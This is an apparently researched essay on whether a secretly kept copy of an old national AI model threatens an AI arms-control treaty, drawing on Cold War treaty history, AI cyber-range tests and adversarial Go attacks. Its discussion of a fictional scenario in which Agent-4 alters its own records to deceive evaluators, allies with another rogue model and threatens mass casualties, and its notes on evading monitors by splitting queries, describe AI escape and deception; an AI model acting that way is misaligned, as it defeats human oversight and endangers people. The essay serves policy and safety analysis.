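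China's recent record provides a rough check. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents reported by Epoch AI were a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, then China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With an α of 0.5 and no exchange of ideas, China would have progressed at roughly a third of the speed of everyone else and fallen about eight months further behind each year. Yet a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan put the entire American lead in 2026 at perhaps eight months, even though the United States had begun restricting chip sales several years earlier.

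Either compute matters less than an α of 0.5 implies or China gets a lot of its progress from abroad. According to the interview summary, Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress and that slowing the United States would slow China too, which favours the second explanation. If he is right, the small gap is poor evidence about α, but it suggests that a programme with few chips can stay fairly close to the leaders as long as it can copy them. Leaked ideas would then be as important to a covert project as the number of chips.

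### When better software speeds up the research

The formula assumes that the hidden researchers' ability stays constant, but the purpose of rebuilding is to improve it. In a 2025 piece for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI systems do all the research on AI software, progress might become self-reinforcing without any new chips, because better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. This would suit a covert project unusually well, because software is the one thing it can expand without anybody noticing.

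New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson's argument therefore turns on a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose that the chips are fixed and that research speeds up in step with the software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer.

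Say a covert project needs two years for its first doubling. Five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, would take it

| r | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 2 | 5.6 years |

and the difference grows with every further doubling. Forethought's central estimates of r were slightly above 1, but the plausible range extended well below it. The data came mostly from periods when people did the research, in areas such as computer vision where somebody had kept good records, and may not say much about AI researchers working on themselves.

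The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million researchers who share a few thousand chips will spend most of their time waiting. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used about ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether companies could make up for scarce compute with more researchers. They could, according to a version of the analysis that counted compute in the ordinary way. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of the experiments that a leading company needs to run, extra researchers were almost no substitute. With so few companies in the data, it is hard to know which result to believe. The second would be very bad for a covert project, which can multiply its researchers by improving its software but can't multiply its chips that way.

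The successor could also improve itself through a feedback loop, and it would start with a better model and far more compute. If both systems are free to improve themselves, a high r probably widens the successor's lead. The covert project in *AI 2040* is dangerous because the deal forbids everyone else from letting AI progress run away this way, so only the cheater benefits. A hidden copy would be in the same position only if the two powers had restrained their joint successor.

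Even a very fast loop would produce only software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats the intelligence explosion separately from the technological and industrial explosions that might follow it. A covert project could go through an intelligence explosion in a concealed data centre, but new weapons and robot factories take up a lot of space, and the successor would be looking for them. So the owner would have to get its advantage from hacking, persuasion, planning or other activities that need little equipment.

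### What published and leaked algorithms add

Plan A would greatly help a covert project. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that under the plan everybody could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and the curves that show how models improve with size. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's researchers can run. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. A government with a hidden copy already has weights, although old ones, and the plan would give it the research it lacks. It could also run experiments openly on the shared system and save its own chips for applying the results.

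*AI 2040* has an example of how this might go wrong. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning after release. Other companies notice within days, regulators argue about whether it is safe, and the American and Chinese presidents shout at each other until both agree to a ban. But by then the preliminary results are public. In a passage quoted by a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040* concedes that such a breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

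Forethought points out that companies under Plan A may study new methods as long as they publish them, and that governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. As the list of forbidden methods grows, a cheater could gain a large advantage almost at once by using them all. Another reader asked what would stop a secret project from doing this. It seems that only the shortage of chips would.

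The AI Futures Project's defence is that some kinds of progress are harder to copy than others. A new design for a neural network can be described in a short paper. A huge library of practice problems, software written for one chip, or a method that only helps in very large training runs is much less useful to a small project. Under the plan, regulators would push companies towards progress that is harder to copy. One participant in the scenario's discussion thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that most of the efficiency gains they could account for were much larger in big training runs than in small ones.

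If that pattern holds, published methods would speed up a covert project less than they speed up everyone else, but it may not hold. A reader of the scenario noted that the human brain may do the equivalent of only about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. By that estimate, 1.5 million hidden chips could run more than a million minds as capable as people, if somebody discovered how to write software as efficient as the brain. Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, expected new kinds of hardware to run today's best models on about 20 watts by the early 2030s. That sounds optimistic, but either advance would make the number of hidden H100s almost irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten gives the gradual improvement of chips and algorithms as one reason a deal like Plan A can't last for many decades.

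A joint successor could also help a government rebuild a rival programme. Both governments would want to inspect its design to confirm that it served them both, and their engineers could take what they learned back to a secret laboratory. If the successor later invented better ways to build AI, the governments could agree not to look at them. That would keep the ideas from a covert project, but neither government could then check what its own system was turning into. They might compromise by letting inspectors see the successor's goals and test results but not its methods. This would work only if inspectors could verify the goals without understanding the methods.

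The owner might also ask the successor for help. The Plan A team thinks a covert project would find it very hard to use the legal, expert-level AI systems for its research, because monitors would check what people asked of them. A successor that knew about the danger of hidden copies should be at least as suspicious as those monitors if a stranger asked detailed questions about training neural networks on old chips. The owner might avoid suspicion for a while by splitting the questions among hundreds of innocent-looking users.

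### Starting with a better model

These estimates are reassuring in large part because the deal in *AI 2040* begins early, about a year before AI systems can fully take over the work of programmers. A member of the team said that covert projects look manageable if the deal starts then. They would be much more worrying if it started after AI systems could fully take over that work, because every cheater would begin with a model that could do a large part of the research.

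Judging by Consensus-1, a joint successor would come later still. By the reader's dates, the covert project in *AI 2040* takes 13 years to reach the level of top human experts and only one more to reach superintelligence. A government that secretly kept a model like Agent-5 would skip those 13 years. It would lack some of the software improvements the project had accumulated by 2043, though a model that good could presumably reinvent many of them.

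The team gives a covert project about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040. Those reassuring odds don't apply to a hidden copy of a late national model, which reached that level before the treaty existed. It is uncertain how much further the copy could get on hidden chips.

The team also concluded that with odds like these a covert project would not be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that China might value slowing America down for its own sake and would come out ahead whether or not its project succeeded. But China would get the slowdown from the deal even if it never cheated. The covert project would add a chance of winning outright, but if it were discovered, the deal could end and America could start racing again.

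If the two powers froze their joint successor at a fixed level, that level would matter a great deal to a government trying to rebuild. To reach a level two years of open progress beyond the old national models, a covert project with 0.5% of the research compute would need about 28 years if α is 0.5, and about ten if α is 0.3. Leaked methods or a strong software feedback loop could shorten either time considerably.

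## The view that the copy matters as a breach of trust or as insurance

A government that discovered its rival had hidden a copy of a model it had promised to destroy might stop trusting the rest of the agreement, without first working out how long rebuilding would take. The rival might reply, perhaps sincerely, that it never meant to use the copy and only wanted a fallback in case the joint successor failed. Neither argument depends on the copy being nearly as capable as the successor.

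### Why a small violation might be serious

The case against tolerating small violations predates the treaties of the late 1980s. Derek Leebaert, who prepared the Heritage Foundation's 1987 paper on verification, thought American officials had grown complacent in the 1970s because they assumed that the risk of detection would deter the Soviet Union, that cheating on such valuable treaties would be irrational, and that any secret gains would be too small to matter. In Leebaert's view, the Soviet Union had since cheated repeatedly, gained from it and faced almost no consequences.

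This is more an argument about Soviet conduct than a principle. Leebaert wrote that the violations had often been militarily significant, which implies that some had not been. The same paper used a threshold for chemical weapons, estimating that about 500 tons of agent would be militarily significant in Europe. That is 500 times the limit that opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted a decade later.

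President Reagan went further, saying in December 1987 that "no violations of a treaty can be considered to be a minor matter" (quoted in the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review*, 1988). Yet he signed the INF Treaty that same month, while his administration was accusing the Soviet Union of violating several other agreements, so he did not treat every violation as a reason to stop making treaties.

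Tolerating small breaches can change the rules, which is one reason to take them seriously. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider 2026), a collection of essays for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, describes a dispute at the Votkinsk missile plant. In December 1993 Russia moved a missile out of the plant but would not let American inspectors use all the procedures that the INF Treaty allowed. The two governments eventually settled on a narrower right to look inside missile canisters. Schneider calls this an amendment to the treaty in practice, made without the Senate's consent. Similarly, a power that found one old model file and did not object would have a harder time objecting to a second.

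A small breach can also point to a larger one. Schneider suspects that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates allow, partly because of its record on other treaties. That goes well beyond the small excess over the New START limit that American officials have alleged, but a milder version of the reasoning is sound. An inspector who finds a hidden copy learns that the owner's declaration was false, and should therefore raise every other estimate that relied on it, including the number of hidden chips.

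### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Krasnoyarsk radar is a good test of the view that every violation matters, because the violation was deliberate, its military value was doubtful, and Soviet sources later explained why it happened.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland might also guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so the ban gave each side long notice if the other began preparing a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk station was 465 miles from the nearest border, according to the Heritage Foundation, and faced across Siberia. American intelligence took about 18 months to notice it.

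The Pentagon thought the Siberian radar station might be an early part of a nationwide defence. CIA officials said it could warn of an American missile attack, and thought it "potentially quite vulnerable", according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986).

The Soviet motive was mundane. The legal sites were in the far north, in places like Norilsk, which had harsh weather and lacked the roads and power lines the project needed. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts who recalled that cost decided the matter and that nobody foresaw the political trouble. Two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*.

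Soviet officials did deceive the Americans, though, by telling them that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note, Vitaly Katayev (1986), who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty. Americans were right if they took the radar as proof that the Soviet Union would knowingly break a treaty, but probably wrong if they took it as proof that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, visits to Soviet military sites in the late 1980s showed that the Reagan administration had exaggerated Soviet capabilities.

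The political damage was out of proportion to any military gain. By August 1988 the United States was refusing to conclude any new agreement on long-range or space weapons while the radar station stood. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, Colin Powell told Reagan that his advisers disagreed about whether to declare a "material breach", a violation grave enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to dismantle the station if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed giving it an international staff. The United States accepted neither offer, and in September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the station without conditions. The next month Shevardnadze admitted "a clear violation",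 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), and demolition began the following spring.

A hidden copy could do similar damage even if it never ran. The joint successor would need new chips, repairs and changes to its instructions, and both governments would presumably have to approve them. A government that had just discovered the other's copy might refuse. The dispute would also be harder to end than the one over Krasnoyarsk. American officials could check that the Soviet Union had taken down a 30-storey building, but inspectors who watched a government delete a file would not know whether it had kept other copies.

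### Proof that brings no response

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments worried too much about catching violators and too little about how to respond. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, he argued that detection might not deter a violator who expected the gains to outweigh the consequences. He raised the question of how to respond in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

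*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé was pessimistic about the answer. He thought the injured government might have other policies that it did not want to endanger by responding, and that world opinion would soon forget the violation. Economic and political sanctions would frighten cautious cheats more than bold ones, and would probably fail without military measures behind them. If the injured government merely rebuilt the forces it would have had without the treaty, the cheat had little to fear, a position Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, a government had to be visibly ready to pay more for defence and to risk a faster arms race.

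With the values used earlier for Dai's handover scheme, 50 for agreement and 40 for rivalry, a power that ends the agreement over a hidden copy loses 10. If it expects to lose only 3 from the copy, it is better off complaining and doing nothing more, and the cheat can work this out in advance. The critics reply that the first breach won't be the last. If four more of the same size would follow, the power would lose 15 by tolerating them all, which is more than it would lose by ending the agreement. Whether to respond therefore depends less on the copy than on what it reveals about its owner's plans.

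The evidence also has to convince other people. Roberts points out that the Reagan administration damaged American credibility with its "Yellow Rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies did not believe these claims. A model file would be worse evidence than a radar station, because the accused government could say that somebody else had stolen the file or that the accuser had planted it.

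A joint successor might allow a milder penalty than ending the agreement. The treaty could cut the cheater's weight in Dai's formula, and so its influence over the successor's goals, from 0.5 to 0.45 if inspectors find a copy. The honest power would gain from imposing this penalty, so the threat would be believable. But if people can adjust the successor's goals after the handover, a hostile government has one more way to try to capture the successor.

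### Why a peaceful government might keep a copy

A joint successor would be a large risk for both powers. It might break down, or the rival's engineers might have hidden a backdoor in it that let them take control. It might also work as intended for years and then turn out to have goals that neither government wanted. A government that had destroyed every copy of its own model would then have nothing to go back to, so officials could argue that keeping one was prudent.

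Thomas Schelling thought governments would reason this way about nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He believed a "responsible" government in a disarmed world would make sure it had such material for a crisis, and would assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

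If he was right, discovering a copy says less about its owner's intentions than the critics of small violations suppose. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival plans to break the agreement, and that a rival with such plans would keep a copy 95% of the time. If only 5% of peaceful governments would keep one, then finding a copy raises the chance of hostile plans to

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

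but if half of peaceful governments would keep one, the result is only about 17%. The argument for insurance therefore weakens the argument from intent. The owner has still lied, of course, and a government that lies for prudent reasons may do it again.

### Deterrence without weapons

A reserve might also prevent the failure it insures against. One power would have less reason to seize control of the successor if it knew that the other could quickly bring back a model of its own.

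Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea in nuclear policy back to 1946. That year's Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. Since no authority could defend a plant against the country it stood in, the report recommended spreading the plants among the major powers. If one country seized its plants, the others could seize theirs.

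Jonathan Schell developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, so a country that secretly rearmed would have to expect others to follow. Schell wanted the abolition treaty to let countries stay ready to rebuild, within agreed limits, so "factory would deter factory" and "blueprint would deter blueprint". Michael Mazarr's 1997 proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals" stopped short of abolition. Countries would take their weapons apart but keep the pieces, such as missiles, guidance sets and warheads, so they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Applied to AI, Schell's version would let each power keep its training code and engineers but no weights, while Mazarr's would let it keep the weights if they were stored apart from any chips.

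Acton (2016) notes that the case for this sort of abolition relies on the same self-help arguments that sceptics normally use against disarmament. A government does not have to trust its rival if it can rebuild in time.

Schelling was unconvinced. He thought a disarmed country should be judged by how many weapons it could produce and how soon. He compared such a country to Switzerland, which had no real army but could raise one within a day. He predicted "a nervous world" in which every former nuclear power would keep plans for rapid rearmament and a list of its rivals' facilities to attack, and whoever got the first few bombs could use them to stop everyone else.

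Schelling's worry is about the length of the head start. Suppose that one power begins to restart its old model and needs a days. The other notices after d days and then needs b days to restart its own. The first power's head start is

d + b − a

days. If both keep openly declared reserves that take 10 days to restart, and each would notice the other within two days, the head start is two days. If one power has a secret copy that it can start in a single day, its head start is 11 days. Two equally fast secret copies would bring it back to two days, but neither government would know that it was safe.

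Bollfrass (2009) replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling overestimated what a handful of bombs could do. Such weapons can destroy cities, but wars usually end when armies are defeated. Major powers that had agreed to disarm would have accepted this and prepared a swift conventional response to any violation. They would also weigh the drawbacks before rearming, so they might be able to resist the urge to strike first.

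Which guide is better for a joint successor depends on whether the successor still works. While it does, it serves the same purpose as Bollfrass's conventional response, and a government gains little by rushing to restart an old model. If the successor has just failed, nothing restrains either power, and an 11-day lead could be very dangerous.

### Keeping the reserves in the open

A copy, like a threat, can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, gives three conditions under which a country can get leverage from the mere ability to build a bomb. The country must be able to make the nuclear material, the stakes must be high, and it must reassure others that it is not already arming. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are well placed to get this leverage because everyone knows they could build a bomb and few people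 think they are building one. The owner of a hidden copy would struggle to reassure anybody once its rival had found out.

An openly declared reserve would avoid this problem. Each power could keep its old weights at home under inspection, or both could put them in a jointly guarded store that neither could open alone, modelled on Wiesner's depots. Which arrangement is better depends on what has gone wrong.

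| Failure | Secret copy | Declared reserve in each country | Sealed store that needs both governments' consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor breaks down | Only the owner can restart | Both can restart | Both can restart |
| The rival captures the successor | The owner can restart | The victim can restart | The rival can refuse |
| The successor has the wrong goals | Useful if the successor has not found it | The successor knows where it is | The successor knows where it is |

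For the first two failures, a declared reserve in each country works at least as well as a secret copy. Secrecy helps when the successor itself is the enemy, or when a rival that has captured the successor might destroy the reserve first. Schelling raised a similar objection to storing warheads under international supervision. The warheads would be gathered in a few known places, and an attacker could also cut the routes back to the missiles. But a secret copy has to stay hidden from the successor, which may be much harder than hiding it from people.

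Reserves have other drawbacks. Harald Müller, a critic of virtual arsenals whom Ford cites, warned that such arsenals would preserve institutions with an interest in preventing full abolition. A national reserve would also need its own engineers and guards, who might lobby to keep it forever. If the successor ran on chips that could run nothing else, as Consensus-1 does in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), each power would also have to keep some old chips to run its copy. Its reserve would then resemble a small covert project, except that it would not be secret, and its rival would want to count the chips often.

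Declared reserves would still be useful outside an emergency, because they would remove the best excuse for keeping a secret copy. If they reduced the share of peaceful governments that kept a secret copy from half to 5%, discovering one would again imply a 68% chance of hostile plans, and the honest power would have a much better reason to act. Declared reserves might also make the powers more willing to sign. Ford notes that the United States has kept warheads in reserve since the Cold War partly so that it could safely reduce the number it deployed.

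### A copy with goals of its own

Everything above assumes that the copy serves its owner, but in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, which retells the events of *AI 2027* with several leading American companies, a copied model pursues its own goals. The American government finds that Agent-4, the most capable model in the country, probably has goals its makers never intended, and orders its shutdown, but copies survive elsewhere. Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen refuse American inspections and start using it. It gains control over weapons in many of these countries and forms an alliance with Deep-2, the leading Chinese model, which also has goals of its own.

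The two models put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. The United States has far more compute, and its new model, Elara-3, will soon be well ahead of them, so they bargain while they still can. They threaten a war that they would probably lose but that would kill a great many people, and Elara-3 agrees to divide outer space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies. The three models then design Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms control treaty and, secretly, their own deal.

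Elara-3 seems to concede a lot. If it had a 90% chance of winning, it gave up an average of 65% of space to avoid the fight. In the scenario, it does this because it is averse to risk, as people are, and to prevent the deaths. Another reason may be that a quarter of the universe is already more than anyone knows how to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found the events a little too fast and too optimistic, and wondered whether the United States would have kept racing and won.

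The governments that relied on the rogue models do worst. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian ones, which realise too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them. China had also frozen its own copies of Agent-4 and kept the weights in case it changed its mind. Those copies play no further part in the story, because a stored model can't act until someone runs it. The risk begins then, and the owner of an insurance copy would be running it in an emergency, with little time to check its goals.

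Agent-4's success is a poor guide to what a hidden copy could achieve against a mature joint successor. Agent-4 was close to the best model in the world and had governments to host it and a powerful ally inside China. It also finished bargaining before the joint successor, Consensus-1, existed.

### Could an old model check the successor?

The insurance would be more valuable if the old model could warn its owner that the successor was going wrong. In the same scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and the less capable Elara-3 test each other for a week by searching each other's memories, setting tasks and looking for signs of deception. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts cannot be sure which model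 to believe.

The test still leads to Agent-4's shutdown. The White House decides that it cannot keep running a model that is more likely than not to have the wrong goals, and the decision is easier because the United States has another model to use. This is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often a weaker model would be right, but it suggests that an inconclusive warning can be useful if the people who receive it can act on it without losing too much.

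A secret copy would be badly placed to give such a warning. Elara-3 had Agent-4's complete memory and logs, and a government department supervised the test. The owner of a hidden copy could not request the successor's memory for the test, or share the results with its rival, without admitting that it had kept the copy. The rival would also suspect a national model of reporting every decision against its own country as a fault. A warning would be more persuasive if it came from two declared models, one from each side.

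Noticing a fault is also easier than correcting it. The experts in the scenario conclude that a model with hostile goals could probably protect those goals from further training, so the only remedy would be to shut it down and train a new one by different methods. The old model would then serve as a starting point for the new one and as a stopgap until it was ready.

The hidden copy might be a bad model to restart from. If the two national models designed the successor, its fault may have come from them, as it does in *AI 2027*. Suppose the successor has a 10% chance of having the wrong goals, and in eight out of ten such cases the national models passed them on. Then there is at most a 2% chance that the successor fails and the copy is a sound replacement, and an 8% chance that the successor fails and the copy has the same problem. An older, less capable model from before the trouble began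 might be better insurance than the latest one.

Someone also has to turn the successor off. If both governments can still do that, they can go back to their declared reserves together, and a secret copy saves its owner little more than a few days. If they can't, the copy has to take back control of the world's data centres from a stronger system already running in them.

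## How weaker AI systems fare against stronger ones in tests

Retaking data centres from a stronger system would be about the hardest job for a hidden copy. Most of its other uses would also set it against a more capable system, or against networks that such a system had repaired. Nobody can test this directly yet, because no joint successor exists. But researchers have measured how much a few months of AI progress help an attacker, and people have pitted weak players against much stronger ones in Go, chess and haggling.

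### A network that the older model never broke into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and measures how far a model can get into them without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately included a weak route in its earlier ranges but not in this one.

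AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newer models solved the test in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
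| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which always succeeded, came out in November 2026, about four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed. Both Astra models had perfect scores, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast.

The conditions helped the attackers, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The range had automatic security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if someone had already broken in. But the models had no internet access, and they had fewer ways in because the range was smaller than most company networks.

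Some of these conditions resemble the hidden copy's situation more than they resemble ordinary use. A government that kept its own model would presumably remove the safeguards, and a copy that was running before the successor took over might already have a foothold. But the tests had no defenders, which is a serious mismatch because the whole argument for dismissing the copy is that a stronger system would be watching.

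AISI's result is also about a stronger attacker and a network that people had secured. It shows that good conventional security can stop one model completely and fail against the next, but not that a weaker AI system fails against a stronger one. If the successor could secure important networks just well enough to stop the old model, the hidden copy would be in the position of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was stopped. On networks that nobody had improved since the handover, it would be more like GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through.

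Zero successes is weaker evidence than it looks, too. Thesis9 notes AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. Suppose that the model really had a 10% chance on each run and that AISI gave it 12 attempts. It would then fail all 12 with probability

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

which is hardly unusual. A government with hidden chips could try far more often. At the same 10%, it would have about a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures cost nothing. Both are reasonable for a simulation, but a real defender would probably notice the first few failures and change something.

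### What a lag of a few months means

The closest commercial analogue to a hidden copy is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Closed models run only on their developers' terms, and the best of them are still ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

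Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, 29 days earlier. The model did not get worse in between, but by this measure any model that nobody improves falls another day behind every day, regardless of what it can do.

The size of the lag depends on the test. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, compared with an average of about four months since January on its general index. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not.

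Developers can also weaken particular abilities before releasing a model. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot reduced that model's skill at writing working cyberattacks before releasing its weights. A government would have no reason to do this to a model it kept for secret use, so the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models may overstate how far behind a hidden copy of the same age would be.

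A gap in months is a poor guide to how two models compare on a given task. The security company Irregular tested two of the same OpenAI models on 226 challenges involving real systems. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That difference is large but much less stark than the one on Zero Energy.

One explanation is that small differences in success rate compound over a long task. An attack on The Last Ones, an easier AISI range, takes 32 steps. If a model must complete every step, cannot retry, and succeeds at each step with probability p, it finishes with probability p³².

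| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The first and last of these models would score only nine points apart on a test of single steps, but 69 points apart on a test of the whole attack. Real models can retry, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but the pattern appears in AISI's results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on ranges. AISI treats the range figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks and cannot always tell why a model stalled.

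This is a disadvantage for a hidden copy that needs to carry out a long operation against a well-maintained network, but it matters less if the copy can find one short task that is enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the fixes. The defenders had already found and repaired those flaws, and the weaker model succeeded because of this delay.

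### The Go program that beat a champion by playing badly

The best evidence that a weak system can beat a much stronger one comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The version in the final paper won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

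The attacking program's main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human players spot this danger fairly easily. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and those games seldom contain such rings, so it had a weakness that ordinary opponents rarely found.

Giving KataGo more computing time helped surprisingly little. When it examined 10 million positions before every move, far more than it needs for superhuman play, the attacker still won 36 games out of 50. A successor with 400 times the compute would therefore not necessarily be safe from an older model, because extra computation does not reliably correct a mistake that the system fails to detect.

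The flaw also proved hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, then trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A Go program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

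Some of the defences worked well against known attacks, but the new attackers found variations that got past them. In each test the defender had to finish training first, and the attacker could then study it for as long as necessary. A joint successor would be in the defender's position if the two powers froze it. If it could keep learning and repairing itself, an attacker would have to start again each time something relevant changed.

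### Whether a hidden copy could train such an attack

To train their attacker, Wang and colleagues needed to show KataGo's network any position they chose and see how it judged that position, but they did not need to read its weights. They had to repeat this an enormous number of times while the network stayed the same, which they could do in private because KataGo is free to download. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

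A government with a hidden copy would probably lack most of these advantages. As one of the successor's two owners, it could ask the successor questions, but millions of strange questions would attract attention. It might steal the successor's weights or divert a machine that ran them, but the successor would then be a much more valuable secret than the old model, and a greater worry for its rival. Finding enough compute would also be a problem, though an attack on one part of the successor's behaviour might take much less than an attack that wins whole games.

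The owner might instead practise on a similar system and hope that the successor had the same flaws. Wang and colleagues tried something similar when they tested their program, without further training, against two other strong Go programs. It won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and about 4% against ELF OpenGo. Those results are remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs, but they would be poor odds for a government that might get only one attempt. The odds could be better if the old national models had designed the successor and passed on some of their flaws.

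People can also learn an attack and carry it out themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. A hidden copy would therefore not have to keep running after it found a flaw in the successor. But it would first have to find the flaw, which was the step that required so much access.

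The successor would be much better placed to use the method, because it could train attackers privately and indefinitely against its own copy of the old model. The weaker side won the Go games, but its method depended on being able to study the opponent, and that favours the stronger side.

A Go player also has to play on an agreed board, and both players know when the game starts, whereas a state can decline to fight where its opponent has prepared, or switch off a system that starts behaving strangely. Nobody was there to correct KataGo when it was losing to an amateur. Two governments that saw their joint successor make an absurd mistake might step in, provided they could recognise the mistake and still had time.

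### Chess with a piece missing

Chess offers a cleaner way to ask how much strength a player needs to make up for fewer resources. Chess ratings predict the weaker player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, from the difference in ratings D:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A chess player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. At 1,000 Elo points below, the expected score falls to 0.3%, or one point in roughly 300 games. The best chess programs are probably at least that far above an ordinary grandmaster, who could therefore expect to score almost nothing against them without a handicap.

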